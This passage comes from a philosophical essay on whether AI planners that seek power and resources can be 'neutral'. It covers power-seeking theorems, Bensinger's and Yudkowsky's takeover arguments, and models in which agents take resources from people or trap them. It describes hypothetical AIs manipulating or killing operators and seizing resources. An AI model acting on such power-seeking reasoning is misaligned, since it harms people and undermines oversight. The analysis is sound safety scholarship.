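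Thorstad tests this reading on himself. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. He thinks different circumstances could not easily have reversed these values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values make a crime the best option. With a hundred possible crimes, the share would be 100 out of 101. But having more crimes available does very little to make him a criminal. He thinks the same could be true of an intelligent agent with reasonable training, which would not need luck to learn that shutdown is better than disempowering humanity.

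Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related objection that he calls "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. Without assumptions about those choices, he says, we learn at most that designers should use some judgement. Choosing a good reward function may be hard, but he thinks that claim needs a separate argument.

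The best reply is that we may be ignorant about what training produces. A forecaster who doesn't know which goal an agent has learned should consider more than one, and relabelling outcomes is a systematic way to generate alternatives. If training has repeatedly rewarded help and punished robbery, she has good reason not to treat the two as interchangeable. But training may provide no evidence about situations unlike any the agent has met, and it can be reasonable to consider a wide range of goals in those cases. Turner and Tadepalli come closer to this kind of evidence by considering rewards that people might really set and asking which of them a learning algorithm could respond to.

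The reply justifies considering several goals, but it doesn't justify giving every relabelling the same weight. It also gives the forecaster no basis for deciding how finely to divide the outcomes that training left open.

The example of the old lady is also less reassuring for a planner that receives its goal from outside. Thorstad's character makes robbery unattractive to him, but a planner with neutrality of aim has no such character, so anything that counts against robbery has to be in the goal. Whether it would plan a robbery therefore depends on what goals people supply. Relabellings are a poor guide to that too, since few people want a plan for robbing old ladies.

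### Goals about whole histories

The goals so far have mostly concerned states of the world. A goal can also concern the whole course of events or the planner's own actions, and Turner shows in *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* that this makes a large difference. He imagines an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects what it sees.

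Suppose there are four pixels and six steps. An agent that starts by flipping the second pixel has five moves left, with four options each, so it can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different sequences of images, while an agent that dies can produce only one. If every sequence has its own value, at least 1,024 of every 1,025 relabellings favour survival, ignoring ties.

If only the final image matters, the majority favouring survival is smaller. An agent that flips exactly one pixel at each of six steps can reach only eight of the 16 possible images, those that differ from the first in an even number of pixels, though Turner counts all 16 as reachable. Counting death, there are nine possible endings, so at least eight-ninths of relabellings favour survival.

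If the goal can also depend on which action the agent takes at each step, a dead agent has 1,024 possible histories, just as a surviving one does. It can still choose among four actions five times, even though its choices don't affect the image. We can then pair each history of the dead agent with one of the surviving agent. Swapping the values within each pair turns every goal that favours death into one that favours survival, and vice versa.

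| What the goal can depend on | Histories or endings after death | After survival | Share favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 8 | At least 89% |
| All the images | 1 | 1,024 | At least 99.9% |
| All the images and actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

In the last case the tendency disappears, and Turner says that optimal behaviour will tend to look like random twitching. He concludes that the tendency towards power comes from caring about observations or states of the world. Gallow gets even odds for one-off choices for a similar reason, since his agents can care about which act they chose.

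A change of description can have the same effect. If every state includes a record of the path that led to it, the map of the world becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. According to *MDPs are not subjective*, the critic whom Turner quotes argued that all states then have equal POWER. In his later post, Turner accepts that one can add the agent's last action to its next observation, but says that this makes a different environment, and that whether it is a good model depends on how the agent represents actions and observations.

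A chess experiment described in the comments on Turner's post shows how much depends on where values are assigned. Beal and Smith had a chess program assign random values to positions and play against itself at different search depths. The deeper searches consistently won, apparently because they chose moves that left their pieces more mobile. A player with more moves available later can choose the best of more random numbers. A program that looked only one move ahead would have no such preference, because it would be choosing at random among its immediate moves.

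Any behaviour is optimal for some goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that begins with this observation. Even a creature that only twitches maximises expected utility under a utility function that assigns a point whenever it makes the twitch it was going to make anyway, and nothing if it does something else.

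Shah's argument shows that Omohundro's case for the drives is missing a step. Omohundro's driver, who circles between three cities, wastes fuel if he cares about which city he ends up in, but loses nothing by his own standards if he enjoys the drive. Coherence alone therefore doesn't imply that an agent will gather resources. We also need to assume something about what the agent cares about, for example that it wants results it can use resources to get.

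This assumption is often reasonable for a planner. People can ask for a particular sequence of actions, such as playing a piece of music exactly as written, but someone who asks for a plan usually wants it to produce some result. The assumption is still about the people who supply goals, and no theorem about planning can replace it.

### Indifference and what remains of "most"

These difficulties are a version of an old problem in the philosophy of probability. According to the principle of indifference, if we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, we should give them equal probabilities. But the same ignorance can lead to different answers, depending on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and we want the probability that the next one has a side of at most 1 centimetre. If we spread the probability evenly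 over lengths, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it over the areas of the faces, which go up to 4 square centimetres, it is 1/4, and over volumes it is 1/8.

The theorems don't assume the principle of indifference, because they only count relabellings. But a reader needs something like it to infer "probably" from "most goals". In his post on the pixel world, Turner writes that two atoms picked at random from the universe are far more likely to be the same atom than a utility function is to favour dying. A commenter replied that this makes sense only if we treat all utility functions as equally likely. Turner answered that his results are not centrally about that case, and that he used it to convey how strong the tendency is. Tarsney's random utility functions also depend on a list of outcomes, because his symmetry condition makes all relabellings of the outcomes' values equally probable.

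Some conclusions hold for any choice of weights because they hold for each goal separately. For example, adding options without changing anything else never makes an optimal planner worse off, unless its goal penalises having them. Claims about shares of goals, or about a planner that is "neutral across goals", require specifying the outcomes, the goals over them and the weight of each goal. Depending on these choices, a planner can be neutral between the doors or favour either one.

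This doesn't make every way of counting equally good. If we divide outcome a into k versions and each of b, c and d into m versions, all of which the planner can choose between, door B's share of the rankings is 3m/(3m + k). The share stays at three-quarters if k equals m, and door B keeps its majority as long as k is less than 3m. If one move leads to a single ending and another to 999, the second move keeps its majority unless we divide the single ending at least 999 times as finely as the others. A large majority can therefore hold even when people disagree considerably about how to count.

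The claim about "most goals" fails if we add a Dreamland, an imagined place with as many extra states as we like, distinguished by which sheep the planner counts. We have reason to discount those states because hardly anyone who gives a planner a goal will care which sheep it counts. If a planner takes its goals from people, it is most defensible to divide outcomes by the differences that matter to those people and to weight each outcome by how often they ask for it. "Most goals" is then a claim about what people want, and evidence about their requests could show it to be false.

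## Is the tendency a fact about the world or about the planner?

We can also argue that good planning leads to power without counting goals, by picking a single goal that is very hard to achieve and looking at all the plans that would achieve it. If nearly all of them involve seizing resources or removing people who might interfere, it hardly seems to matter who does the planning. The danger would come from the task, and returning such a plan would not make the planner partial.

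### The danger in the task

Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, makes this argument in detail. He uses "plan" for a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a hard-to-reach state, and he counts thoughts and written text as actions. He considers drawing a plan at random from all those that could be written in a formal language, weighted by length. We know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human technology, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). He thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

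Bensinger argues that a task this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats. Both steps endanger people, because our bodies and the food, water and air we need are resources, and because we could interfere, for instance by building a rival AI. He makes this claim about the vast majority of successful plans, not all of them. He thinks the danger surprises people because nearly all the impressive plans they have seen came from other humans, who share many of their values and ways of thinking.

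A plan drawn at random has no author with goals of its own. If such a plan would still be dangerous, then a planner's neutrality offers little protection, because it could return a deadly plan without any ulterior motive.

### Plans that somebody else carries out

The argument has roots in a September 2021 conversation between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ngo asked about a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select those plans. He said that if a superintelligent AI designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

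Yudkowsky had tried to make the same point by asking people to picture an AI that maximises paperclips as a broken, mindless time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers leads to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. He described the link between the killing and the extra paperclips as "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers".

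Ngo then described a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would work in that situation. He thought this differed from a system that chooses what to tell people as a means to its own ends. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner was coherent and would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But if someone gave it the real world as the hypothetical situation, it would return dangerous plans without any change to its workings. He also warned that training a system on hypothetical situations might not produce one that cares only about hypothetical situations.

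Yudkowsky did not think it would be enough to train such a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the task and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. When Ngo suggested asking only for short, high-level plans, Yudkowsky said that the danger comes from how hard the system has to work to find the plan. A program that just prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is perfectly safe, but it doesn't help Ngo work out how to do so.

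In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how much it helps to have people carry out an AI's plans. Shah thinks the AI would then need to be more intelligent to cause extinction, because its plan would have to be complicated enough to hide the result from the people following it. Yudkowsky thinks an AI whose plans are much too weak to save the world might as well be a rock, and he sees no significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to do so. His example of a powerful plan is megabytes of instructions for building nanomachines, which no human could check.

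When people carry out a planner's plans, they stop the ones whose harm they can see and want to avoid. Shah is right that this changes which plans happen, even if the planner stays the same. Yudkowsky's example shows that this safeguard is weakest for the hardest tasks, which are the ones Bensinger has in mind.

### Most goals or most plans?

Turner answered this argument in January 2026, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. By "psychology" he means anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, including its goals and its methods of search. He thinks people who locate the danger in the space of plans have confused instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, with a different claim that he calls success-conditioned convergence. This second claim is that most plans that achieve some hard goal involve dangerous behaviour.

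The two doors show how much these claims can differ. Door B's 75 per cent share of the rankings is convergence over goals. But every successful plan for reaching outcome a uses door A, and every successful plan for reaching b uses door B, so the share of successful plans that use door B is 0 or 100 per cent, depending on the goal.

The claims also support different inferences. According to *Instrumental convergence*, someone who finds a huge machine strung with superconducting cables can conclude that technologically advanced aliens built it, even without knowing what it does, because many different goals would lead to using such cables. That inference depends on convergence over goals, whereas Bensinger's argument works for a single goal if it is hard enough.

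Turner argues that both claims need an assumption about how an AI selects its plans. Convergence over goals depends on how the AI turns a goal into a plan, which is why retargetability matters. Convergence over successful plans depends on how likely the AI is to choose each one, and an AI averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people. Bensinger weights plans by length, which is one such assumption.

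Turner uses an example to separate what depends on the world from what depends on the planner. He imagines having a few minutes in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to a room of bananas and the other to a room of apples. No plan will get him both kinds of fruit in that time, whatever he wants and however he thinks. This trade-off comes from the world, but whether he goes for the apples, goes for the bananas or stays in the hallway depends on his psychology.

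He then compares two rules for choosing a plan. A pure success rule picks the plan with the highest chance of success:

f(Plans) = argmax Pr(success | p), over all plans p.

A constrained rule does the same but is limited to safe plans. The difference between the two rules' chances of success is the "alignment tax". On Turner's account, the size of this tax depends on the world, and whether the AI accepts it depends on the AI's psychology. The danger comes from the task itself when no safe plan exists, as with the goal of torturing everyone forever, and only from how the AI chooses when safe plans are easy to find. Turner expects both to matter in the cases in between.

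His formula also separates Bensinger's claim that most successful plans are dangerous from his claim that gathering resources and removing threats makes success more likely. If 999 of every 1,000 successful plans are dangerous but the safe one has the best chance of success, an optimal planner will choose the safe one. The number of dangerous plans matters more for a planner that tries plans in no particular order and stops at the first one that works. An optimal planner would be dangerous because of the second claim, which is about the world and amounts to saying that the alignment tax is above zero.

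Bensinger's slogan is that the danger is in the task, but the rest of his post relies on a view about how plans are selected. He argues that current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are more like random draws than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he admits that neither is a good approximation. He also says that a safe system would need machinery for drawing plans from a much narrower range. Yudkowsky likewise told Ngo that very little is necessarily true of all possible designs, and that his claims were about what the easiest designs would do by default. Neither denies that a different selector could return different plans, but both doubt that people will build one in time.

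The choice of weights is harder to defend. One commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that a preference for short plans is very different from a preference for simple models of the world that generate plans. For example, a short chess program can produce a long and intricate game. A short text also cannot contain all the engineering needed to emulate a brain, so a short plan that succeeds may have to delegate the work, perhaps to a program that searches for a solution itself. Much of the danger would then depend on how that program selects its plans.

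### Gas in two containers

A reader of Turner's essay accepted that selection matters in principle but doubted that this settles much. Suppose somebody closes a sliding door between two equal containers of gas. She will almost never trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left, and the usual explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, about 14 per cent of arrangements of 100 particles have more than 55 per cent on the left, but fewer than one in 10²³ arrangements of 10,000 particles do.

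A device that tracked the particles and moved the door extremely fast could beat these odds. But we can usually explain why an ordinary person fails to trap most of the gas on one side without mentioning that they lack such a device. The reader suggested that "most programs that would produce a brain emulation also kill humanity" could likewise be a good first explanation. The reader wasn't sure the two cases are alike, but thought the possibility of a better selector wasn't enough for Turner to show that they differ.

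Turner disagreed in part. He denied that the problem lies in the programs themselves rather than in how we generate them, even if most such programs are deadly. He added that how much psychology explains depends on the task and its alignment tax. The reader answered that it is still fair to blame the space of programs if everyone understands that this implies weighting the programs evenly.

The count works for gas because the person closing the door ignores where the particles are, and because physicists have good evidence that weighting the arrangements evenly predicts how real gases behave. A planner does pay attention to its plans, but only to the features that matter to its goal or its method of search. If harm to people affects neither, the planner resembles the person at the door, except that it will favour harmful plans wherever harm improves the chance of success. If people have trained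 it to reject harmful plans, it is more like the tracking device, though perhaps an unreliable one. There is no comparable evidence that weighting plans evenly or by length predicts which plans real AI systems produce. The reply therefore shows that Turner's point of principle doesn't refute Bensinger, but it gives us little reason to accept Bensinger's count.

### Posting a letter

A small errand shows what each side gets right. Someone asks a planner how to get a letter into the post box before the last collection. The short plan is to take the neighbour's bicycle and ride there. The longer plan is to ring her bell, ask to borrow the bicycle, and walk if she says no. Taking it without asking might leave her stranded. Suppose the chances of success depend on the time left as follows:

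| Time left | Take the bicycle | Ask first | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | 100% | 100% | None |
| Twenty minutes | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| Five minutes | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

These numbers describe the world and are the same for every planner. If the goal is only to post the letter, an optimal planner with twenty minutes left will take the bicycle. It has no separate preference for taking the bicycle and would ask first if that worked better, so the asymmetry in this case comes from the world, not the planner.

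Now suppose the goal awards 100 points for posting the letter and deducts 10 for taking the bicycle without permission. With twenty minutes left, taking it is worth 99 − 10 = 89 points and asking is worth 96, so the planner asks. With five minutes left, taking it is worth 90 − 10 = 80 points and asking only 20, so the planner takes it. The strongest point in favour of Bensinger and Yudkowsky is that the harder task leads to the harmful plan even though the goal and the planner are the same. To make the planner ask with five minutes left, the goal would have to deduct more than 70 points.

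A planner following Turner's constrained rule would ask first in all three cases. If the person who supplied the goal also ruled out taking the bicycle, the planner is following the goal. If the planner applies the rule unprompted, it gives up part of what the person asked for in order to protect the neighbour, so it lacks neutrality of aim. Many people would still prefer that planner, especially the user's neighbours.

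How strongly a planner responds to the world also depends on how it chooses. With twenty minutes left, taking the bicycle raises the chance of success by only 3 points, yet the optimal planner takes it every time. A planner that chose each plan in proportion to its chance of success would take it 51 per cent of the time. If we instead draw a successful plan at random, halving a plan's weight for each extra bit of length, and the plan that includes asking is 10 bits longer, the draw selects taking the bicycle 99.9 per cent of the time. But a planner that aims for the best chance of posting the letter must take the bicycle every time, since asking even occasionally would bring its overall chance below 99 per cent.

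With three hours left, the planner can choose either plan. Both are certain to work, so both are optimal for a goal that mentions only the letter. A planner that checks short plans first will take the bicycle, while one that avoids disturbing people's belongings will ask. Neither the world nor the goal explains why the two planners choose differently.

In this case, relabelling neutrality has the stranger implication that the planner must bring about "letter posted, bicycle taken" and "letter posted, permission asked" equally often, because swapping their values leaves the goal unchanged. The planner would have to choose at random, and half the time it would take the neighbour's bicycle for no benefit.

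Turner's "psychology" covers both the goal and the way of choosing, which makes sense for an agent with its own goal. When someone else supplies the goal, the two have different sources. That person decides how much success to give up for the neighbour's sake, and the planner's way of choosing settles whatever the goal leaves open. The goal can leave a lot open, because people seldom list everything they care about. Someone who asks for help with a letter is unlikely to mention the neighbour's bicycle, but may be horrified by a plan that involves stealing it.

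## Are resources and open options neutral means?

A neighbour's bicycle would help someone post a letter, fetch medicine or visit a friend. Something that serves almost any goal seems to favour no goal in particular. If so, money, tools and open options are neutral means, and a planner that gathers them is still neutral. Political philosophers argued about nearly the same idea in the 1970s, when asking how a society should divide income, liberty and opportunity.

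### Rawls's primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it or what they would want from life. Because people behind this "veil of ignorance" can't tell which position would satisfy them most, Rawls proposed that they compare shares of "primary goods": rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. He presumed that a rational person wants these things whatever else she wants.

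Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* treats Rawls's argument as an earlier use of the idea behind instrumental convergence. Another is Kant's argument that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their goals, and therefore have reason to want a world where people help one another. Rawls, Kant and Bostrom all begin without knowing what an agent wants, but Rawls and Kant conclude that people have reasons to cooperate, while Bostrom concludes that a machine would have reason to take everything it can.

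Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods are not equally useful for all conceptions of the good, which are views about what makes a life worth living. Wealth and liberty greatly help someone who wants to pursue a private project without interference. They are much less help to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. Adina Schwartz made a similar objection in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). Her example was a socialist, influenced by Marx's early writings, who believes that a good life consists in fulfilling work and that much wealth gets in the way.

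The socialist complains that money does little for her own plans and that other people's money may destroy the society she needs. Suppose she lives on a shared farm that takes twenty households to run. If the other households become rich enough to buy food elsewhere and eight of them leave, the farm fails, even if she refuses the money herself.

Rawls had already pointed out that nobody has to accept more wealth than she wants, but this answers only the first complaint. In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), he replied that a just society need not suit all ways of life equally well, as long as it gives them a fair chance to win and keep followers. He doubted that we should regret the loss of a way of life that can't survive where people are free to leave it.

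Rawls later changed the basis of the argument. In "Social unity and primary goods", a chapter in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he described primary goods as what people need as citizens, who can cooperate on fair terms and can form, revise and pursue their own conception of the good. He imagined one person who is content with milk, bread and beans and another who is distraught without expensive wines. Equal incomes leave the second person less satisfied, but he thought this was fair, because people are partly responsible for the tastes they develop. In "The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good" (1988), he answered the charge of an arbitrary bias towards individualism and accepted that neutrality of effect is impossible, since any set of basic institutions will influence which ways of life survive.

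Nagel and Schwartz were therefore right that all-purpose means serve some purposes better than others, and Rawls largely conceded this in his later work. He still thought primary goods were a fair basis for distribution, but he no longer justified this by claiming that they were equally useful to everyone.

### Where the comparison with planners breaks down

A forecaster who doesn't know a planner's goal is in much the same position as the people behind Rawls's veil. POWER resembles an index of primary goods because it measures how well a position serves goals in general, and Nagel's objection applies to it too. Room B has more POWER than room A, but it is useless to somebody who wants only outcome a. The same difficulty is exact in the case of Tarsney's easily pleased and hard-to-please planners, since no single index can rank positions correctly for both.

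Unlike the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the planner is given its goal from the start, so it doesn't have to presume that wealth is useful. If Schwartz's socialist asks for a plan for her own life, an optimal plan will include fulfilling work and no more money than it requires. In this respect a planner can suit her better than Rawls's scheme, which has to use one list of goods for everybody.

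But it offers her neighbours less protection. Rawls's people don't know who they will turn out to be, so each has a reason to look after whoever ends up with least, whereas a planner knows whose goal it is serving. This helps explain why similar premises lead Rawls to fair shares and Bostrom to a machine that takes everything. The lover of expensive wines also has to pay for them out of his own share, but a planner whose goal requires many resources is limited to a share only if the goal or some outside rule sets one.

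### Can a tool carry values?

Money and planners are tools, and on a familiar view tools are neutral until somebody uses them. Joseph Pitt defends this view in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). He holds that values belong to people, who make and use things for reasons, and that we won't find them by inspecting the things themselves.

Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technologies are not neutral means. One of his examples is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner thought that research and large-scale farming had reinforced each other for so long that the benefits were always likely to go to the same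 people, without anyone plotting against small growers or farm workers.

Pitt could accept all these figures and reply that people chose to build and buy the machines. He and Winner disagree more about whether we should describe the machine as having values than about who lost their jobs. Pitt's position supports the claim that planners are neutral in aim, while Winner's example counts against the claim that they are neutral in effect.

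Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes take a middle position in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). On their account, a thing embodies a value if its designers meant it to serve that value and its design serves it when people use the thing properly. A sea dyke, for instance, embodies safety. An unintended side effect does not count, however large, so the harvester does not embody hostility to small farms.

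By this standard, a planner embodies respect for property if its designers taught it to ask before borrowing a bicycle, and it embodies a preference for door B if they secretly gave it that preference. An ordinary optimal planner's tendency to gather money is only a side effect of its design. That doesn't excuse the designers, who may have known about it and released the planner anyway.

### What does it mean for resources to help?

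To call something an all-purpose means, we need to know what it is to help with, or "promote", a goal. Sharadin finds that neither of the two main accounts of promotion supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of success above some baseline, but choosing that baseline is difficult. Sharadin imagines Artie, an academic who wants tenure and will probably publish regularly.

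| Course of action | Chance that Artie takes it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before Artie decides how often to publish, his overall chance of tenure is about 91 per cent. If that is the baseline, publishing sporadically counts as harming his prospects, even though it is much better than publishing nothing. To avoid this, Sharadin compares one action with another. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

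Bostrom's claim therefore depends on which amounts of resources are compared. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an agent will seldom have only those two options. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be much more dangerous, but many goals don't provide one. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

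On the other account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal's description more closely. Counting another grain of sand on a beach brings the world closer to one where somebody has counted every grain. But if you already have a million dollars, getting one more brings the world no closer to one where you have bought gum.

Sharadin also considers open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He adds, much as Gallow does, that trying to get vast resources is different from having them, and that the attempt can fail in worse ways than an attempt to get moderate resources.

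Comparing one action with another suits planners well, since an optimal planner compares each plan with all the alternatives. But it also weakens the gum example, because an optimal planner, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, would get a second dollar if that made success even slightly more likely and had no downside by the standard of the goal. Sharadin's example depends heavily on the words "right now", which make any delay count against the goal.

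The account based on fit is less helpful for understanding planners. A planner needs the key to a locked door to reach any of the outcomes behind it, even though having the key doesn't make the world look like any of them. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with a probabilistic one.

His argument is strong against the claim that almost every goal calls for extreme resources. It is less reassuring about planners that take goals from people, because people often choose open-ended goals. A company may well ask its planner for as much profit as possible. His reply that seeking vast resources is risky still applies to that planner, but the risk depends on how capable the planner is and who could stop it.

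### When one person's power is another's loss

One person's power, in the formal sense, need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the others would go along. Each of them therefore has what Tarsney calls absolute power over the pizza.

This works only because the friends give way. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben could each get any pizza they liked, no matter what the other did. If Ann insisted on only mushrooms and Ben on only olives, the one pizza would have to satisfy both, which is impossible. So at most one person can have this firmer kind of power. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

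Resources differ in whether one person's use of them prevents another's. Ann and Ben can both know the way to the post office, but they can't ride the same bicycle in different directions at the same time. Energy, land and water are more like the bicycle, so a planner that needs them may have to take them from somebody.

### The region the agent doesn't care about

One might expect a planner with no interest in other people to leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, examine this expectation with a model of an agent in a universe made of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and decides which of its resources to use there. Actions can consume resources or produce them, and some actions are possible only with the right resources. The agent's utility depends on the final state of each region:

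U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region ends in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and gives back whatever it needed to get started. Building solar panels is an example, since they take energy to make but later generate more than that. If the agent is indifferent to the region where people live and can get a cheap lunch there using resources that an optimal strategy leaves unused, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from that region. Another optimal strategy may take none, because the agent may have no use for them. But if those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any outside help, every optimal strategy takes some.

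The result also covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose it can get 40 points elsewhere without the region's resources and 47 with them, while the state of the region is worth between 0 and 5 points. Leaving the region alone gives it at most 40 + 5 = 45 points, and taking the resources gives it at least 47, so it takes them. If the state of the region could be worth as much as 10 points, the theorem would not determine whether the agent takes the resources.

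They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently destroy any bit to gain a unit of energy, and can use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. If the goal covers only a region that reads 0000, the agent can burn two of those bits and turn the other two into 1s. But if the region next door reads 1011, it can burn those four bits instead and turn all four of its own into 1s. Anyone who valued the pattern 1011 loses it, even though the agent's goal is indifferent to that pattern.

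Caring about the region next door does not guarantee its safety either. An agent that wanted 1s there too would leave at most one 0 and burn or change any others, whether or not the people living there wanted that.

Several writers had suggested that powerful AI systems would trade with people or ignore them. In this model, the agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking people's resources. Richer supplies of energy in space don't show that people would be safe, because the agent could use both those supplies and Earth's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that sunlight alone delivers on the order of ten million joules a day to each square metre of land. They think it would be hard to argue that a powerful agent would use up more resources collecting Earth's than it would gain from them.

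Their theorems are simple, by their own account, and depend on several conditions. The agent must have a use for more resources, which it lacks under some goals. Only the final state counts in their model, so delay doesn't matter, whereas Gallow's agent that had to fetch milk quickly had good reason to avoid detours. The model also assumes that the agent can find the best strategy, however complicated, and treats other people only as part of the environment, as Turner and colleagues' model does. Even so, it shows that an agent indifferent to people can still have a reason to interfere with them. For example, a planner whose goal gives no weight to the neighbour's garden may treat it as a source of soil and firewood.

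### Two agents in a maze

*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, 2022) extends POWER to worlds with two agents. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI, and both move around a grid. In the main experiments, Harris and Suo draw the two agents' reward functions independently, so one agent's goal gives no information about the other's.

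Agent H first learns the best policy for its goal while Agent A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze that policy and let Agent A learn the best response to it. This order represents their assumption that a powerful AI would learn much faster than a human. They repeat this for many pairs of goals, then calculate each agent's POWER at every pair of positions from the value its policy achieves against the other agent.

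Next, they measure the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A correlation of 1 means that their POWER rises and falls exactly together, and a negative correlation means that one agent tends to have little POWER in positions where the other has a lot. On a three-by-three grid, with 81 pairs of positions, the correlation was about −0.5 when the agents' goals were independent and exactly 1 when their goals were identical. It reached zero when the goals themselves had a correlation of about 0.2.

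Harris and Suo also used a maze with 31 open cells. They first let the agents occupy the same cell, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of positions, and then banned this, which leaves 930.

| How far ahead the agents look | Correlation when they can share a cell | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| A short way (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| A long way (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The ban made it milder for short-sighted agents but stronger for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way. With far-sighted agents, Agent A had the most POWER exactly where it could trap Agent H in a dead-end corridor. As the experimenters raised the discount rate, signs of this blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

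The figures without the ban are weaker evidence of competition for space than they appear. Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that each agent's reward depends on where both agents are. Although the agents' goals are statistically independent, Agent A's moves therefore change the rewards available to Agent H, even if the two never touch. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents could pass through each other, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 961 pairs would be exactly zero.

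The corridor is better evidence of rivalry, because one agent physically stops the other from leaving. But Agent H can't learn from what happens to it. It keeps the policy it learned while Agent A was moving at random, whereas a person who saw the danger might stay out of the corridor. Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

Similar conflicts can arise when an AI system is trying to help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) describes tests of AI assistants in small grid worlds with more than one person. The assistants tried to increase the "empowerment" of one person, the user. Empowerment is roughly her influence over her surroundings, and increasing it seems a neutral way to help someone whose goals are uncertain. This could significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards. Trying to empower the people jointly made the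 problem less severe but reduced the user's reward. Schwartz's socialist had a similar complaint, since means that leave one person free to pursue any goal can change the surroundings that someone else needs.

### Three verdicts

There is a good case that the tendency towards power is neutral, because the planner favours no goal for its own sake. If money no longer helped, a miser would still want it, but an optimal planner would have no reason to gather it. Anyone who dislikes the plan should therefore object to the goal, or to the circumstances that make money so useful. Rawls similarly held that the state can be neutral in its aims, although its effects will always be uneven.

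This is convincing about the planner's aims, but the comparison with Rawls is weaker as a defence of its effects. Rawls accepted uneven effects in a society where everyone already had basic rights and a fair share of resources. The definition of a planner includes no such protection for the people the planner affects.

Those people have reason to conclude the opposite. A village might have one private well and a planner that answers 1,000 requests during a dry month. The requests are about cooking, washing and gardening, and none of them mentions the well's owner. For 750 of them, the best plan takes 10 litres from the well without payment, so the owner loses 7,500 litres. The planner isn't biased against him, but he could still have predicted heavy losses before anyone made a request.

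These losses tend to fall on people who have something useful for many purposes, can't easily protect it, and aren't mentioned in the goals that others give the planner. The planner's effects are therefore uneven, though uneven effects are common. A map of the village would also lead people to the well, and we don't usually call maps partial. But a planner that works out how to get past the owner's fence contributes more to his loss than a map does.

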